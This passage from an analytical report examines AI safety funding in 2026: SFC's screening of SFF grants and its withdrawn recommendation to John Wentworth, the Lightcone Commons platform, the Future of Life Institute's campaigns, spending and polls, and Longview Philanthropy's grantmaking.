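The correction made only a limited difference to applicants, because SFC itself could still refuse a grant. In an update the same day, which Manifund quotes, Ashkie wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He confirmed that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended for funding.

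SFC said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. The first standard is fairly narrow, and SFC can usually apply it by reading what a person has published. To apply the second, SFC has to predict how other people will react, and reasonable people could disagree about almost any hard-hitting campaign.

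Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped evaluate the 2026 round, describes a protest that shows how the two standards differ. In *Open Thread 428* (2026), he recalls marching with the campaign group Pause AI from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's and then to X's, with a friendly police escort. When someone tried to start the chant "You will not replace us!", a slogan with far-right associations, other marchers shushed them. The first standard gives no reason to refuse money for a march like that. Under the second, one official might see a peaceful crowd that restrained its own members, while another might see chants outside a company's door.

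Neither standard limits advocacy itself. A group that lobbies quietly for a strict law could satisfy both, and a mathematician who called for violence would fail the first. So SFC's reasons in September differ from the aim Zach described in July. SFC may have changed its policy in between, or it may have used the eligibility rules as a rough way to exclude grants it considered harmful.

If AI brings more chaos, SFC expects more AI-related grants to carry serious risks, and it plans to decline more of them and consult the panel more often. It expects to do less of both if things become calmer. This policy would affect confrontational groups most when they thought their work was most urgent.

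### Whether SFC should refuse grants

SFF's method of choosing grants is a good reason for some kind of screen. The S-Process favours projects that excite one recommender, even if others dislike them. This works well when the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but less well when a project could do harm. Suppose each of twelve recommenders has a 5 percent chance of badly overrating a harmful project. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides. Recommenders read each other's notes and Tallinn can overrule them, so the real risk is probably lower, but those safeguards depend on someone noticing the problem.

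A campaign that will probably succeed can still be a bad bet. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of doing $1m worth of good and a 20 percent chance of provoking a backlash that does $5m worth of harm. Its expected value is 0.8 × $1m − 0.2 × $5m, or −$0.2m. A funder who puts the chance of a backlash at 10 percent gets +$0.4m. Two funders can therefore agree on how good success would be and how bad a backlash would be, yet disagree about whether to fund the campaign. Most disputes about confrontational grantees probably depend on estimates like these, for which there is little data.

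Much of the harm from a backlash would fall on other organisations. If a grantee publicly advocates violence, legislators may become less willing to meet anyone in AI safety, including researchers who had no say in the grant. That is a reason to ask those researchers what they think, and they may also know things about an applicant that a part-time recommender doesn't.

But they also have their own interests. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund received $1.06m in SFF's 2025 round, and FAR.AI received $919,000. An organisation that seeks money from the same donors may gain when they reject a rival, because they can spend the money elsewhere. It may also hold a different theory of impact. A research group that works with frontier labs and an applicant it criticises could honestly disagree about whether attacking the labs or cooperating with them does harm. None of the four named members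 campaigns mainly for a halt to AI development, though some of the other five may. An applicant who doesn't know who raised an objection can't answer it or judge how balanced the panel is.

Screening may also change what outsiders infer from an SFF grant. When any recommender could get a favourite project funded, SFF could plausibly say that a grant showed only that one person liked the project. Once SFC refuses some grants because of their effects, outsiders may reasonably think that it approves of the rest. SFC will then find it harder to disown a grantee who later embarrasses it.

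Limiting advocacy grants could also conflict with what the donor wants. Most of the restrictions on Tallinn's list need new laws, and legislators rarely pass laws against the wishes of a powerful industry unless someone campaigns for them. A rule against funding advocacy in general would make those restrictions harder to achieve, but a rule that excludes only calls for violence would have little effect on them. The effect of the standard on inflaming debate depends on how SFC applies it.

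There is therefore a fairly strong case for letting SFC refuse some grants, but little case for how it went about this in 2026. It could have published its standards before the April deadline, while applicants could still decide whether to apply and before recommenders had done their work. That would have avoided much of the uncertainty without obliging SFC to arrange any grant it thought harmful.

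### What the round recommended

SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. By mid-October, according to Manifund, they totalled $63.13m across 115 grants to 114 organisations, more than twice the upper end of SFF's estimate.

| Source of the recommendation | 2025 | Estimate before the 2026 round | 2026 | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $14.97m | $10m–20m | $13.49m | 21% |
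| Freedom Track (3 people) | $13.99m | $2m–4m | $31.22m | 49% |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $1.80m | $2m–4m | $8.02m | 13% |
| Averaged recommender | $3.58m | none | $10.40m | 16% |
| Total | $34.33m | $14m–28m | $63.13m | 100% |

Tallinn provides $34.10m of the total and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03m, in the first SFF round with more than one donor. Tallinn's contribution is almost the same as the $34.33m recommended in 2025, so Moskovitz's money accounts for the whole increase. Tallinn's contribution alone also exceeds the top of SFF's estimate, which suggests that Moskovitz's joining did not lead Tallinn to give less.

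Moskovitz's participation looks different from Good Ventures' 2024 decision to leave several areas that it thought were stretching its leaders too thin. Giving through SFF lets him support unfamiliar work without asking his own staff to evaluate it. That may be part of the attraction, though it would also leave him associated with grants he did not choose. There is little evidence that SFC began refusing grants to reassure him. SFC's page on the panel names neither donor and bases its case entirely on SFC's own responsibility, and Moskovitz is also paying for a second platform that has no comparable screen.

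The Freedom Track was by far the largest. Its three recommenders directed an average of $10.4m each, compared with $2.7m on the Fairness Track and $2.2m on the Main Track. In 2025 the Freedom recommenders provided nearly all the money for MIRI and Encode, two of the clearest advocates on the list. If their successors had similar preferences, advocacy may still have received a good deal of money despite SFC's refusals. But the 2025 Freedom recommenders also gave large sums to RAND and other conventional policy groups, and SFF changes its recommenders from round to round, so we can't tell from the track totals how much went to advocacy.

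Even a full count of the advocacy grants would show only what remained after the screening. Measuring the screening's effect would also require knowing which grants SFC refused, how much the recommenders had wanted to give, and whether other donors made up the difference, since Tallinn or Moskovitz could still pay a group directly after SFC refused it.

The total fell by about $1.4m in the two weeks to mid-October, and SFF warned that details of some recommendations might change again. It gave the same warning in 2025, explaining that some grants might fall through because they were too difficult or slow to finalise. A lower total therefore doesn't by itself show further screening. In at least one case, however, SFF said publicly that it had withdrawn a recommendation because of what the recipient had said.

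### The withdrawn recommendation to John Wentworth

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, was among the theorists SFF supported in 2025. SFF included him in its recommendations of 30 September but withdrew its support on 3 October. According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned after the announcement of public statements he had made, which it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended amount. His name no longer appears in the 2026 recommendations.

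In the explanation Manifund quotes, SFF judges Wentworth's statements without repeating them, and Manifund's account includes no reply from him. Readers therefore can't tell from it what he said or whether SFF was right to object. The explanation does show that SFF's concern with public conduct extends beyond advocacy groups. Wentworth's field is among the furthest from campaigning in AI safety, and SFF gave his statements as its reason, not any fault in his research.

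The timing probably made the decision harder on both sides. A researcher can start to rely on a grant as soon as a funder announces it, and withdrawing it in public draws attention to the statements the funder wants to keep at a distance. But removing his name without explanation would have left other grantees guessing. They now know that a funder can withdraw a recommendation because of what they say outside their work. Some will see that as an ordinary condition of accepting a donor's money, and others may become more careful in public, even on matters where their candour would be useful.

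### How well the amounts reflect what recommenders believe

The problems Zach describes in *SFF is very suboptimal* weaken the link between a recommender's beliefs and the size of a grant, though most of them have nothing to do with advocacy.

SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One early task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each, and score each from 0 to 4 for interest. Zach thinks he read no application in full, and says recommenders often worked from AI summaries. Recommenders then had to enter their estimates for each applicant as curves. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7m, and the software would have used that limit as a deliberate estimate for every applicant if nobody had noticed. The recommender changed some of the curves after Zach objected.

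Matching pledges added another source of error. Zach guessed that most recommenders didn't understand how SFF calculated them, and that several had left the settings at their default values. He also thought that recommenders paid too little attention to whether their grants would replace money from Good Ventures, which is often happy for other donors to leave it to support the organisations it fully funds. Moskovitz is also a donor to SFF, so if recommenders send his money to a group that Good Ventures would have funded anyway, they may only be moving his money from one account to another.

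The amount each recommender directs is also a poor measure of belief. Zach notes that SFF sets this amount at the end, and that it tends to rise with the time a recommender puts in. The Freedom recommenders' large total could therefore partly reflect long hours, as well as the donors' agreement with their views.

SFC replied in the comments that recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50, and that the software let them divide up the deeper investigations. After Zach complained of lost notes, SFC checked its logs and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that the software had cut short. It also said that Speculation Grants had provided more than $8m in April and May for groups that couldn't wait. These corrections answer some of the complaints about workload, but they don't show that the curves or the pledges reflected what recommenders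 meant.

Zach expected the results to be "moderately good", probably with over half the value that a better system could have got from the same money. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, agreed with his specific criticisms but remained positive about SFF. Mowshowitz has served as a recommender four times. He has consistently spent more than the suggested 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He would have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had. Both men thought the process needed repair, but neither thought its results were arbitrary. The amounts are still useful for telling strong support from none, but small differences between them mean little.

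### Lightcone Commons: funding without vetoes

Zach hoped that SFF's donors would move to a new system if it turned out better. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure and whose team helped develop SFF's software, launched that system in July 2026 as Lightcone Commons. It keeps the core of the S-Process but has no tracks, and evaluators don't have to look at every application. Habryka doesn't restrict whom evaluators may recommend. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make.

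Lightcone Commons explains part of its purpose much as a critic of SFC might, complaining that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees" because they care more about good publicity than about impact. It does not name SFF, and SFC would reject the description, since SFC's stated concern is harm. But the two platforms differ about what the organiser of a grant is responsible for. SFC believes it shares responsibility for whatever the money does, while Habryka wants to provide neutral infrastructure for people who strongly disagree.

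A donor who dislikes a project on Lightcone Commons doesn't pay for it. Suppose one donor would give a project up to $100,000, and a second donor with three times the budget would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the first donor pays $25,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second donor pays the last $50,000 alone. If the first donor drops out, the second can still cover the full $150,000.

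This does not separate the donors completely. When the cautious donor funds a group that both donors favour, the other donor saves money and may give it to a group that the cautious donor considers dangerous. A donor who wants no part in such grants would have to consider the whole round as well as their own list.

Habryka also keeps some discretion. He selects all the evaluators except those whom donors bring with them, so he influences the results before anyone recommends a grant. Lightcone Commons can refuse to pass a particular grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the donor can then pay the recipient directly. The practical difference from SFC is therefore larger than the legal one, because a project that SFC refuses drops out of SFF's recommendations, while one that Lightcone Commons refuses can keep its place, and other donors can share the cost.

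#### Who pays and who advises

The two largest named donors are the same as SFF's. At the launch, Habryka gave a tentative list for the first round, which Manifund records.

| Funder | Planned for the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| Two anonymous donors | over $3m and over $2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund, which was about to close | about $2m |
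| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These sums come to a little over $24m, near the top of Habryka's first estimate of $15m to $25m. The platform later raised its estimate to about $45m. At the start of November, its site still listed Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other identified funders, but it gave amounts only for the two funds and no longer mentioned the anonymous donors. The source of roughly $20m of the increase is therefore not public. Tallinn or Moskovitz may have given more than planned, or new donors may have joined.

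By then Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators, including Mowshowitz and Alexander, who had just worked on SFF's round. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come from MIRI, which argues for halting the race to superhuman AI, so at least two evaluators don't object in principle to confrontation. Others include Habryka himself, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Stuart Buck, who works on reforming how science is done. Evaluators normally receive 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them, on top of the platform's 3 percent, so an evaluator would earn $60,000 on $3m. This fee rewards careful work but also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like.

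Mowshowitz thinks the platform arrived at the right time, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI may soon have a lot of money to give away. He fears that most of it will go to safe, easily explained projects, or to cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes. For a confrontational group, a new donor of this kind could matter more than SFC's decisions. But his argument depends on unusual projects being, on average, better than they look to cautious people. SFC worries about the minority that are much worse than they look, and without vetoes, each donor on the platform has to spot those projects alone.

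Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that its grants were decided and a report on them was out. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had already said on 1 November that the funders would give it $275,000. Few people would object to a prediction market, so this grant doesn't test the platform's promise the way a grant to a group that SFC had turned away would, particularly if Tallinn or Moskovitz helped to pay for it.

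## The Future of Life Institute: public pressure against the race to superintelligence

SFF decides how much of other people's campaigning to fund, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both makes grants and campaigns under its own name. FLI is an American charity founded in 2014. Its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, runs it. Tallinn has sat on its board from the start. FLI believes that the public already opposes the race to build superintelligence, and that politicians who feel this opposition will pass laws that every company has to obey.

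### Why FLI appeals to the public

In the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human*, a web page for supporters, FLI warns that Big Tech is racing to build uncontrollable systems that will replace people. It tells readers that they "have the power to do something about it". Together with its other statements, this gives roughly the following theory of impact:

1. Companies are competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.
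2. Nobody knows how to control such a system.
3. A company that stops alone loses to its rivals, so the companies will not stop by themselves.
4. Most people don't want superintelligence, but politicians hear more from the industry than from them.
5. Open letters, polls and advertising show politicians how strongly voters feel.
6. Legislatures pass rules that bind every company, so that none of them loses by waiting.

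Tallinn makes much the same argument about the race. FLI also claims that the public already agrees with it and mainly needs organising. If that is right, a campaign only has to make politicians notice an existing opinion, which is easier than creating one.

FLI also favours none of the labs, whereas a funder who thought a careful company could build superintelligence safely might want that company to win. Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built them, so even the winner would not benefit. In an essay on FLI's website, he calls on people to "close the gates on AGI and superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches humans across most kinds of work.

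### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

FLI at first called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls, in a 2015 open letter that FLI says has 11,251 signatures. By March 2023 it wanted the labs to stop. Its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked them to suspend training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 33,000 people signed, but the labs did not pause, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. That fits FLI's view that labs won't stop by themselves. It is weaker evidence that they never would, because a lab could refuse to stop alone and still be willing to stop with the others.

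FLI's next appeal went further. In October 2025, it gathered scientists and public figures behind a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), gives the full text, a single sentence with two conditions for lifting the ban. A broader document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), followed in March 2026, after a coalition had drafted it in New Orleans that January.

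| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | 2026 declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Development of superintelligence, and some dangerous designs |
| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | The same two conditions |
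| Who signed | Over 33,000 people | Over 50,000 people soon after the launch | 908 people and 313 organisations |

The 50,000 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The declaration's total is smaller partly because FLI invites only organisations and prominent individuals to sign it.

Replacing a fixed period with conditions shifts the burden of proof. Labs could have resumed training after six months without showing that anything had become safer, whereas under the later texts they would have to wait until others were convinced. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But a legislature would have to decide whose agreement counts as a scientific consensus and how to measure public support. If it set a very high standard, a few dissenters could keep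 the ban in place for good.

A lawmaker would also need to define what the ban covers. Regulators can confirm that a system outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks only after someone has built it, which is too late to prevent its construction. The declaration partly deals with this by ruling out designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It also requires powerful AI systems to have an off-switch that lets their human operators shut them down promptly. An inspector could test the off-switch on an existing system, but it would do little if the operator was a company in the race and preferred not to use it. Tallinn's list goes further by including a switch that authorities could use.

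Most of the declaration's 33 principles are about other things, such as monopolies, privacy, addictive chatbots and legal personhood for AI. It overlaps heavily with Tallinn's six restrictions, and includes liability for developers, labels on AI-generated content, and independent oversight bodies with the power to prohibit a system. By calling for labels and oversight bodies, FLI is pursuing parts of Tallinn's programme that SFF's recommenders mostly passed over in 2025.

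### Child safety as the way in

According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, Tegmark considers child safety the most promising source of political pressure for testing AI before release. He expects a law on superintelligence to start there, because once such tests are compulsory, lawmakers could extend them to wider risks. In line with this plan, one principle in the declaration would require companies to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness.

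A child safety law could help by establishing that a company must pass a test before selling an AI product, and by creating officials with the staff and powers to judge the results. Adding a test for help with biological weapons would then take an amendment rather than a new system. American drug law developed in a similar way. Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to prove that drugs worked.

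The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug that stays in the laboratory harms few people. A superintelligent system might be dangerous during training or while only company staff used it, in which case a test before release would come too late. Extending the tests to wider risks would therefore also mean running them earlier, at a stage that has little to do with children. Legislators might also feel that they had dealt with AI once they had protected children, and lose interest in the other risks.

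FLI has had some success with the first part of the plan. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from AI. FLI and the agencies will produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, with a focus on AI companion apps. Neither measure requires companies to test anything, but they may make such a requirement more likely, since a record of reported harms would give legislators a reason to act.

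### Eight published grants

The eight grants on FLI's 2025 list reflect the same interest in reaching new audiences.

| Recipient or project | What the money supports | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) | General support for research on AI risk and advocacy of that research | $2,300,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | General support for shaping policy, promoting research and building a community | $1,950,000 |
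| HITRECORD | Films, television and online content about AI | $1,000,000 |
| Institute for Family Studies | A project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" | $550,000 |
| Unmasking AI, Organized Intelligence, Existential Hope and the Talos Fellowship | Reporting on AI companies, religious discussion of AI, hopeful visions of the future, and training for European policy careers | About $1,280,000 in all |

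HITRECORD is the company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the 2025 statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) says the family institute produces research that people across the ideological spectrum respect. Organized Intelligence is based in Utah and draws on several faiths. A funder interested only in technical safety would have little reason to support the family institute or Organized Intelligence, but FLI needs conservative and religious voters if it wants bipartisan laws.

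Roughly a third of the $7.08m went to work that is mainly advocacy, counting every grant except those to CARMA, IASEAI and the Talos Fellowship. If CARMA and IASEAI also spent their general support on advocacy, the share would exceed 90 percent. None of the eight grants is purely for technical research.

### What FLI spends on its own campaigns

The eight grants are a small part of FLI's spending. FLI's *2025 Grants* describes them as only some of the year's institutional grants and adds that FLI made many others through calls for proposals. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 put all its grants at $26.7m, almost four times the total on the list. The table compares that year with the previous two, using FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024.

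| Spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | $9.20m | $7.26m | $26.72m |
| FLI's own programmes | $6.10m | $8.58m | $17.60m |
| Management | $1.02m | $1.55m | $1.87m |
| Total | $16.32m | $17.40m | $46.19m |
| Marketing and communications, within the total | $0.96m | $1.86m | $5.79m |

FLI's marketing spending grew sixfold in two years and made up 13 percent of its total spending in 2025. Marketing is the narrowest reasonable measure of FLI's own advocacy. If everything in its own programmes counts as advocacy, the share is 38 percent. The true share is probably in between, because those programmes also include research, such as Aguirre's work on control, and a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices. Both figures leave out advocacy by grantees and sister organisations such as Future of Life Europe.

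In 2026 FLI began to spend much more on advertising. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced up to $8m for a campaign called Protect What's Human, which could cost more than all eight published grants combined. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, several of which were considering AI laws. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a local news site, reported that the North Carolina part cost $1.2m and tried to convince state lawmakers that they were running out of time to act.

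Lobbying registers capture little of this, because they mainly record paid contact with officials. FLI has hired the law firm Dentons to lobby in the United States, at a total cost of about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that compiles the filings. For the European Union, FLI declared €446,619 for 2024, including staff pay and a consultancy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*. That was about 5 or 6 percent of what it spent on its own programmes that year. In Germany, Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), the official entry, lists three people who lobby for FLI and mentions occasional meetings with members of parliament, but FLI declared €0 in spending there for 2025. Its activity in Germany may have been too small to count, or FLI may use a narrow definition of lobbying. As a public charity, FLI must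 keep its lobbying within legal limits, but advertisements that promote regulation in general, without urging people to contact legislators about a particular bill, may not count towards those limits.

FLI barely depends on fundraising, so it can publish an advertisement that annoys people without worrying that donors will leave. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces its tax filings, shows contributions of $670.5m in 2021, nearly all of it a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network. FLI gave away $372.7m in 2022, so that year is not a useful comparison with others. In 2025 a single donor, the Lightcone Foundation, supplied 99 percent of its income. Aguirre sits on that foundation's board, and the foundation may hold what remains of Buterin's gift. Despite the name, nothing in the accounts links it to Lightcone Commons. FLI's *Finances*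 reports that individuals and new donors gave only $85,000 in 2024, and that FLI refuses money from Big Tech and companies trying to build AGI. Its donations are therefore a poor measure of how much the public supports it.

### Less money for young researchers

FLI's early grants went mainly to scientists. Elon Musk paid for its first programme in 2015, which gave about $7m to 37 research projects, an average of $189,000 each. FLI funded a second round of research in 2018, and it lists fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from 2022. The 2015 programme and the 2025 list are almost the same size, but the largest cultural grant of 2025, to HITRECORD, was about five times the average research grant of 2015.

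FLI has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme, and it is not taking applications in autumn 2026. The fellowship had covered five years of fees and stipend, with the stipend set at $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. FLI's one open programme is the Digital Media Accelerator, which supports people who make online content about AI safety. It accepts applications all year, but FLI does not publish grant sizes. In September 2026 FLI gave priority to content on the industry's "race-to-replace", the growing harm from advanced systems, and the risk of losing control of them.

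The change follows from FLI's beliefs about timing. When it announced the 2025 statement, FLI wrote that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 might finish in 2031 and then need more years to produce useful results, while a video can reach voters before the next election. And if Aguirre is right that nobody is close to controlling superintelligence, FLI has to delay it to give research time to help.

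FLI has clearly changed what it invites people to apply for. In autumn 2026, its main research fellowship is closed to applications, while video makers can apply for funding at any time. FLI may still support technical research. It has not said that the fellowship is over, and the $19.6m in 2025 grants missing from its list may include research.

### Whether the public wants what FLI wants

FLI's polls show wide agreement with its aims. In October 2025, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95 percent includes anyone who was undecided or wanted some other change, so the 64 percent figure is the better measure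 of support for a prohibition.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Sixty-nine percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe, 72 percent wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm, and 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Eighty percent chose human control with strong oversight, while 10 percent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Voters who wanted both moderate rules and rapid progress had no statement to pick, so the method probably overstates support for strict limits. Support for prohibition was 64 percent in an earlier poll, but the increase is not good evidence of growing support because the wording and the people polled were different.

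A voter can also agree with a statement without caring much about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The foundation wants people to worry about AI safety, so it had no reason to play down their concern. The finding fits FLI's choice to advertise about families and work, and supports Tegmark's decision to lead with children. It also suggests that politicians could satisfy most worried voters without restricting superintelligence.

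### Whether public pressure changes the law

The best American evidence for FLI's theory is that two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed in 2025. NOTUS, a political news site, reported that they failed because members of both parties opposed them. The industry had wanted a single national framework, so legislators resisted it on an issue it cared about. FLI's advertising began in February 2026, so it can't have caused either defeat. Its earlier work may have helped, but so may state officials who wanted to keep their powers. Keeping existing state laws is also much easier than passing a national prohibition, which Congress has not yet come close to doing.

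In Europe, FLI's stated aim in Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) was for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and the final law does. In Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke* (2025), FLI asked for compulsory testing by independent experts in the code of practice that accompanies the law. The final code includes such testing for the most capable models, with exceptions. Many others wanted the same provisions, and ChatGPT's release during the negotiations had made general-purpose models hard to ignore. If FLI deserves some of the credit, its share is probably due mostly to a few specialists who met officials, at a fraction of the cost of an advertising campaign. This is closer to Muehlhauser's view that quiet policy work has produced most concrete progress.

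Elections might give public opinion more force, but the early signs in 2026 were mixed. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that no candidates were clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by technology executives and investors, still had $31.5m. Public First Action, an AI safety group separate from FLI, had raised over $80m by the end of June. Its organisers told Axios in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the surge in donations reflected a backlash against industry spending. They have an interest in saying so, and $20m of the total came from Anthropic. Still, the group had raised $20m in ten days, which suggests that attacks on supporters of regulation can help them raise money.

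FLI could test its effect more directly by comparing changes in opinion and in legislators' votes in the five states where it advertised with those in similar states where it didn't. A large difference would be much better evidence than another national poll. The comparison would also show other funders whether the $1.2m spent in North Carolina had any effect.

### Polarisation and lost access

Critics of confrontation worry that it will turn AI safety into one political party's cause, which that party's opponents will then reject. FLI answers that the industry is doing the polarising. When it announced its campaign, it accused "Big Tech anti-regulation PACs" of spending heavily on the fight, and said that regulation has wide support among both parties' voters, including President Trump's. Aguirre said that the campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human". Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications,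 told the Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue has Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side.

The list of names is a fairly strong reply to the worry about partisanship. Few campaigns include both Bannon, who was Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. But FLI's language may divide the public from the technology industry. In its campaign, FLI accuses companies of trying to replace people and refers to "Silicon Valley-anointed candidates". A politician who depends on the industry's support, or who fears falling behind China, could come to see any AI safety proposal as an attack. SFC would have to judge whether advertisements like these violate its standard against work that would inflame discussion.

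Such a broad coalition is hard to keep together. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the spirit of the declaration but issued its own statement with eight policies on issues such as collective bargaining, copyright and worker training, none of which mentions superintelligence. The unions would have good reason to accept a weak law on frontier AI if Congress offered them most of what they want in return. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, records a different complaint, that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would protect large companies from start-ups. The declaration opposes AI monopolies, but large companies can usually afford strict testing rules more easily than start-ups can.

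FLI does not seem to have lost its own access to labs or officials through confrontation. FLI reported in December 2025 that five leading AI companies had answered the survey for its safety scorecard for the first time. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's AI work, signed the declaration. FLI also lists itself as a member of the Partnership on AI, which includes large technology companies, and of an AI safety consortium run by a US government agency. Florida's governor worked with FLI while its advertisements were airing in other states.

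This evidence has limits. Answering a survey takes a company little effort, and refusing might look worse than a poor score. A company that wanted to punish critics could stop sharing unreleased models with outside researchers. The researchers who lost access might have no connection to FLI, and they would find it hard to prove why the company had become less helpful.

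## Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic: policy expertise, international cooperation and less-funded risks

Unlike FLI, which wants as many people as possible to notice its work, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures mostly look for grantees themselves, decide in private and publish only some of the results. They expect to direct up to $400m between them in 2026, about two-thirds of the smaller funders' total, yet outsiders know far less about their grants than about SFF's. What they publish suggests that they trust specialists more than the wider public, and that each looks for risks or places that other funders neglect.

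### How Longview chooses

Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors. People who give more than $1m a year get research, recommendations and reports on results. They can give directly to grantees or to one of Longview's funds. Manifund reports that Longview directed over $75m in 2025 across all its causes.

Longview Philanthropy says in its statement of principles, *Grantmaking*, that it counts every individual equally, including those not yet born. It reasons that if people act wisely today, almost everyone who will ever live will live in the future. A disaster that cut off that future would therefore be far worse than its immediate death toll suggests, so Longview concentrates on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It also practises "hits-based giving", an idea from venture capital in which a few great successes make up for many failures.

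Before Longview recommends a grant, its staff ask what would happen without the money, why the project might fail and what harm it could do. Donors get a written report with numerical predictions and the strongest case against the grant. At least two staff members must think the opportunity is exceptional.

The two-person rule makes Longview more cautious than SFF, where one enthusiast can be enough. In the earlier example of twelve evaluators, the chance that at least one badly overrates a harmful project is 46 percent, but the chance that at least two do is 12 percent. The rule also makes a funder who wants hits more likely to miss them. If each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of seeing the merit of a strange but excellent project, the project has a 72 percent chance of getting enough support when one supporter is required, and a 34 percent chance when two are. Colleagues who discuss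 a project don't judge it independently, so the real difference between requiring one supporter and requiring two is probably smaller.

### The Frontier AI Fund, chips and American policy

Longview's main AI fund is private. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20m between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1m to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The recipients work on research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy aimed at influencing how companies develop frontier AI and how governments regulate it. These activities cover nearly everything an AI safety funder could support, so without the recipients' names or each activity's share of the money, it is unclear whether the fund mostly supports technical research or campaigning.

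Longview offers the fund's first report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Even a full public list of the fund's grants would cover only $11.1m, less than a fifth of the $60m or more that Longview directed to AI safety in 2025. Most of the rest presumably went from donors to grantees on Longview's advice.

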